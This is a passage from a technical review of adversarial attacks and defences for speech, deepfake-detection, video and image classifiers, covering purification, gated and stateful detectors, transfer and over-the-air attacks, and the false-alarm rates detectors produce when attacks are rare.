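In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) tested purification, which adds noise to a clip and then removes it. They used 900 sentences from Common Voice and Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. Before purification, between 71% and 94% of the altered clips produced the attacker's phrase, depending on their length. After two steps of purification, none did.

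The purifier also damaged ordinary speech. For the longest sentences, the share of characters that DeepSpeech transcribed correctly (one minus the character error rate) fell from 86% to 65% on clean clips. On attacked clips it was 40% after purification, so the attack no longer succeeded, but the transcripts of what the speaker said were still poor.

The detector compares transcripts from before and after purification, much as WaveGuard does with simpler transformations, and flags the clip if the character error rate between them exceeds 0.57. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacked clips but also flagged 19% to 24% of the clean ones. The attack accounted for only the recogniser, not the purifier or the detector. The tests of WaveGuard suggest that the attack's success rate of zero may not hold if the attacker knows about these defences.

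The system in Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, faced a stricter test. The recogniser in this case is a network that tells synthetic speech from genuine speech, and the attacker wants it to accept a deepfake. A detector, which they call the gate, decides how much purification each clip gets:

1. Purify the clip lightly and run the recogniser on both versions.
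2. Subtract the purified version's "genuine" score from the original's. Light purification should weaken an attack a lot and change a clean clip only a little.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold based on clean clips, purify the original strongly and use the recogniser's answer for the result.
4. Otherwise, use its answer for the original clip.

The gate lets the system use a strong level of purification that would do too much damage if applied to every clip. In development tests with a recogniser called AASIST, purifying every clip at that level gave an equal error rate of 6.3% on clean clips and 24.4% under an L-infinity PGD attack. With the gate, these rates fell to 2.3% and 9.3%.

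Kayhan and Yan then attacked the whole chain. At each of 20 steps, the attack ran the light purification, the gate and the strong purification, and averaged the gradient over eight random runs. The equal error rates below come from this adaptive test, which used 120 deepfakes and 120 genuine clips.

| Recogniser | Deepfakes flagged, unaware attacks | Deepfakes flagged, adaptive attack | Equal error rate, no defence | Equal error rate, full system |
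|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 93.0% | 33.3% | 64.2% | 25.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 94.4% | 34.2% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

About two thirds of the altered deepfakes now got past the gate, many with a score difference just below the threshold. A likely explanation is that the attack's objective changed at the threshold. When the gate flagged a clip, the attack targeted the purified version's score, which narrowed the difference. When the gate let the clip through, the attack targeted the original's score, which widened the difference again.

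The full system still had a much lower error rate than the undefended recogniser, but the attack was probably far from the strongest possible. It calculated the gradient as if purification had no effect, the same shortcut that made WaveGuard's LPC transformation look unbeatable at first. The attack raised RawGAT-ST's equal error rate to only 23% even with no defence in place. On AASIST, rounding the samples alone gave a lower error rate under adaptive attack (16.7%) than the full system did, although Hussain and colleagues had evaded rounding with a more thorough attack. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that more steps or more random runs might strengthen the attack.

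### Purifiers for video

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied diffusion to whole videos instead of separate frames. Its purifier produces several partly cleaned versions of the video, adjusts each to disrupt adversarial noise while keeping neighbouring frames consistent, and combines the recogniser's predictions for them by vote. The adjustment and voting are also meant to make the attacker's search get stuck before it finds a good solution.

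The adaptive attacks targeted the purifier and the recogniser together. The table gives the recogniser's accuracy on 101 videos from UCF-101 that it had classified correctly before the attack. TT is a video attack that combines gradients from copies of the frames in different orders.

| Attack | Budget (0–255 scale) | Unaware version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4 | 94.1% | 100% |
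| PGD | 8 | 85.1% | 100% |
| PGD | 16 | 73.3% | 100% |
| TT | 4 | 55.4% | 80.2% |

The attacker who knew about the purifier did worse than the one who did not. Purification reduced accuracy on clean videos to 96%, but accuracy under the adaptive PGD attack was higher than that, and quadrupling the attack budget made no difference. An informed attacker can always submit the clip that an uninformed attacker produced, so knowing about a defence can't make the best available attack weaker. The adaptive PGD attack must have been failing to find changes that work. The most informative figure in the table is therefore the lowest, 55%, which came from an attack that did not take the purifier into account.

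Jiang and colleagues tried stronger attacks. One that calculated the purifier's gradients more accurately reduced accuracy to 89%, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced it to 73% on 30 videos. Both are still above 55%.

A year later, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, reported a much larger effect from an adaptive attack. Their purifier breaks up the adversarial pattern by replacing a random part of the video's pixel values with noise, and a network then fills in the missing parts. They trained one version on videos altered by PGD and another on random noise alone.

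They attacked their own purifier and several others with DiffHammer, an adaptive attack designed for purifiers of this kind, at a budget of 8. The table shows the share of videos that had fooled the recogniser but were classified correctly after purification, averaged over two collections. DiffPure is a diffusion purifier originally designed for images, and temporal shuffling randomly reorders the frames.

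| Purifier | Unaware PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| FMVP, trained on random noise | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| FMVP, trained on PGD | 87.5% | 22.0% |
| FlowPure | 79.0% | 14.0% |
| DiffPure | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| Temporal shuffling | 72.5% | 5.5% |

Training on PGD helped the purifier against PGD but weakened it against the informed attacker. The paper's comparison of components obscures this because its row for the complete system gives the best result for each attack, though no single version achieved them all.

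Both papers also tested DiffPure, which allows a rough comparison. At the same budget, its accuracy was 41% under Jiang and colleagues' adaptive PGD attack and 8.5% under DiffHammer. The recognisers differed, and the diffusion models may have too, but a gap this large is another reason to test VideoPure against a stronger attack.

FMVP can also work as a detector. Its score is the size of the first correction the network computes, which tends to be larger for adversarial videos. The AUC was 0.98 for PGD and 0.79 for a subtler attack by Carlini and Wagner. Tang and colleagues report these results only for attacks designed without regard to the defence. The DiffHammer attack targeted the purifier and the recogniser, but not the detector.

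### Attackers without the weights

An attacker who can't get a system's weights can design an attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, measured this with four speaker-verification networks while assembling AdvSV 2.0, a collection of about 630,000 adversarial recordings. (This is not the team behind MMCert.)

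The success rate depended heavily on the substitute. Recordings designed to fool RawNet, which works directly on the sound wave, fooled the other three networks 11% to 23% of the time, while those designed to fool ECAPA succeeded 49% to 78% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which substitute to choose can use several at once. Recordings designed to fool three networks also fooled the fourth 89% of the time when it was RawNet, 70% when it was ECAPA and 67% when it was ResNet.

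These were attacks on recognisers without a detector. In earlier transfer experiments, attacks transferred well to the detector by Metzen and colleagues but hardly at all to TalkNet. If both the recogniser and the detector are hidden from the attacker, the same recording has to transfer to both, which is presumably harder, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

### Playback through the air

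Some systems accept sound only through a microphone, so the attacker has to play the recording aloud. Loudspeakers, echoes and microphones distort it, and Carlini and Wagner's early recordings no longer worked after this distortion. Wang and colleagues trained a network to imitate the distortion caused by particular combinations of loudspeaker and phone, then used the network while designing the attack. This raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points on average, and they report that at least 33.5% of attacks still worked after playback.

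The conditions favoured the attacker. The loudspeaker was 30 centimetres from the phone in a soundproof studio, and the simulator could model specific devices. In a noisy kitchen, with an unknown phone on the other side of the room, the success rate could be much lower. But an attacker who can play a recording several times doesn't need a high success rate.

The same team trained a detector only on genuine speech and tested it on the collection. The detector had an AUC of 0.95 and an equal error rate of 11.2%. The recordings targeted the speaker-verification networks, so this result applies to attackers who ignored the detector.

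### Watching a series of queries

An attacker without the model's weights or a good substitute model can still submit thousands of slightly different inputs and see how the answers change. The series looks suspicious even if no single query does, so a stateful detector records earlier queries and looks for groups of near-copies.

Blacklight, a detector of this kind for images, rounds the pixel values, divides the image into short windows and converts each window into a code. If too many codes match those of earlier queries, it flags the image. The codes match only when the rounded windows are identical. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) exploited this by changing one randomly chosen pixel in each window by a full rounding step. This changed nearly every code but left most of the image unchanged, and a standard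 query attack with this addition evaded Blacklight.

An older attack, OARS, first probes the detector to measure how much random noise it takes to avoid rejection. It then adds that much noise to its queries.

Lee and colleagues designed a detector to resist both methods. It works in two phases:

1. Compare each query with earlier ones, using coarser rounding and secret random numbers, and collect similar queries into a sequence.
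2. Once a sequence contains at least 15 queries, test whether the recogniser's confidence in its first answer follows a pattern over time.

The second phase is meant to reduce false alarms. Pictures from a fixed security camera resemble each other, but the recogniser's confidence should vary unpredictably from one to the next. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the confidence tends to drift.

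The researchers hid 50 attack queries at a time among thousands of ordinary images and camera stills. Across five attacks and two image collections, the detector caught at least 98% of the attack queries. Its average false positive rate was 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight at its recommended settings. Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from camera stills. The new detector identified an attack after an average of 20 to 45 queries, whereas two of the attacks normally need more than 20,000 to succeed.

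In the adaptive test, OARS never succeeded against the first phase within 50,000 queries, though on ImageNet it had beaten Blacklight in 35% or 55% of attempts, depending on the attack it was combined with. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to defeat the second phase, perhaps by sending independent queries in random order or mixing in similar but harmless ones to hide the drift.

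Other attackers make too few queries for the detector to catch them. A transfer attack may need only one, and the audio attack by Abdullah and colleagues needed fewer than 15, so it could finish before the second phase began. An audio or video version of the detector would also need its own measure of similarity, and the recogniser's confidence might drift in footage of a moving scene even without an attack.

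### Limits that a deployment can enforce

A service that runs its models on its own servers can limit access by counting queries, returning only a label instead of exact probabilities, withholding the detector's score and drawing new random numbers for every input. These limits disappear if the operator ships the model inside a phone app, because an attacker can extract the model and query a private copy as often as necessary.

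Other limits are only assumptions. The operator usually has no way to make sure that the weights stay secret, that no good substitute exists, that playback will ruin the attack or that the attacker will alter only one stream. If anyone can open several accounts, a limit on queries per account also relies on the assumption that the attacker will use only one. Lee and colleagues point out that several accounts are enough to bypass detectors that examine each one separately. A detector that compares queries from all accounts does not need that assumption.

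How a recording reaches the system can determine which kind of limit applies to an attacker. If users upload video files, they control both sound and picture. If a bank's own terminal records the customer, someone with only a loudspeaker can change the sound but not the picture. This limit holds as long as nobody can tamper with the camera, cover it or put a screen in front of it.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

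Suppose a service receives a million clips, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 90 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean clips. Fewer than 1% of the flagged clips are attacks. At one minute per flagged clip, a person would need 168 hours to review them all.

A second detector with the same error rates can catch more attacks or reduce false alarms, depending on how the operator combines the two. The table assumes independent errors.

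| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flag if either detector fires | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Flag only if both fire | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Under the last rule, which requires both detectors to flag a clip, an informed attacker has to evade only one detector and can choose the weaker one. The second rule forces the attacker to evade both, but it produces twice as many false alarms. The detectors' errors on clean clips are also unlikely to be independent, since the same hiss or poor lighting may trigger both. In that case, the last rule would leave many more than 100 false alarms.

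Several of the detectors above have false positive rates much higher than 1%. At the 11.2% equal error rate on AdvSV 2.0, the service would get about 112,000 false alarms per million clips. At the rates that Kühne and colleagues reported, it would get at least 190,000.

### Consequences for design

These results favour putting a robust recogniser behind the detector. In Kayhan and Yan's adaptive test, about two thirds of the altered deepfakes got past the detector and reached a recogniser that had not been trained to resist attacks. Image experiments provide more direct support. After an effective adaptive attack, the best surviving defence that used a detector was less accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on adversarial examples. The claim that the two would work better together than either alone is an inference, and the theoretical link between detection and classification limits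 how much the detector could add.

Checks should use evidence that the attacker cannot alter. The odd-one-out experiments support this for attackers who can alter only one stream. A separate camera or a second microphone would give a deployed system the same advantage, but this is an inference, and it does not hold if the attacker can reach that device too.

Experiments support limiting feedback to attackers who rely on many queries. The OARS attack, for example, depends on feedback from rejections, so a service could record a flag and act on it later instead of refusing the input immediately. None of these studies tested how much a delay would help, and delaying would be a poor choice when the input could unlock an account or start a payment.

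Because attacks are rare, many flags can be false, so the response to a flag should do little harm when the flag is wrong. For instance, a voice assistant could ask the user to confirm a purchase instead of locking the account. Another option is to purify flagged clips, and the gate's results on unaware attacks show that this can preserve accuracy on clean speech. However, it is slow. On a workstation graphics card, an average clean clip took 8 to 15 seconds, and strong purification alone took 24 to 45 seconds. An attacker could exploit this by submitting many clips designed to trigger the gate, so the operator also needs to limit how much processing one user can cause.

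Experiments support testing the assembled system, since both FMVP and the gate did far worse once the attack included them. The test should also cover what happens after the detector flags an input, and count an attack as successful whenever the system does what the attacker wanted, whichever stage let it through. For example, if the system asks the user to confirm a flagged purchase, an attack can succeed either by evading the detector or by getting a false confirmation.
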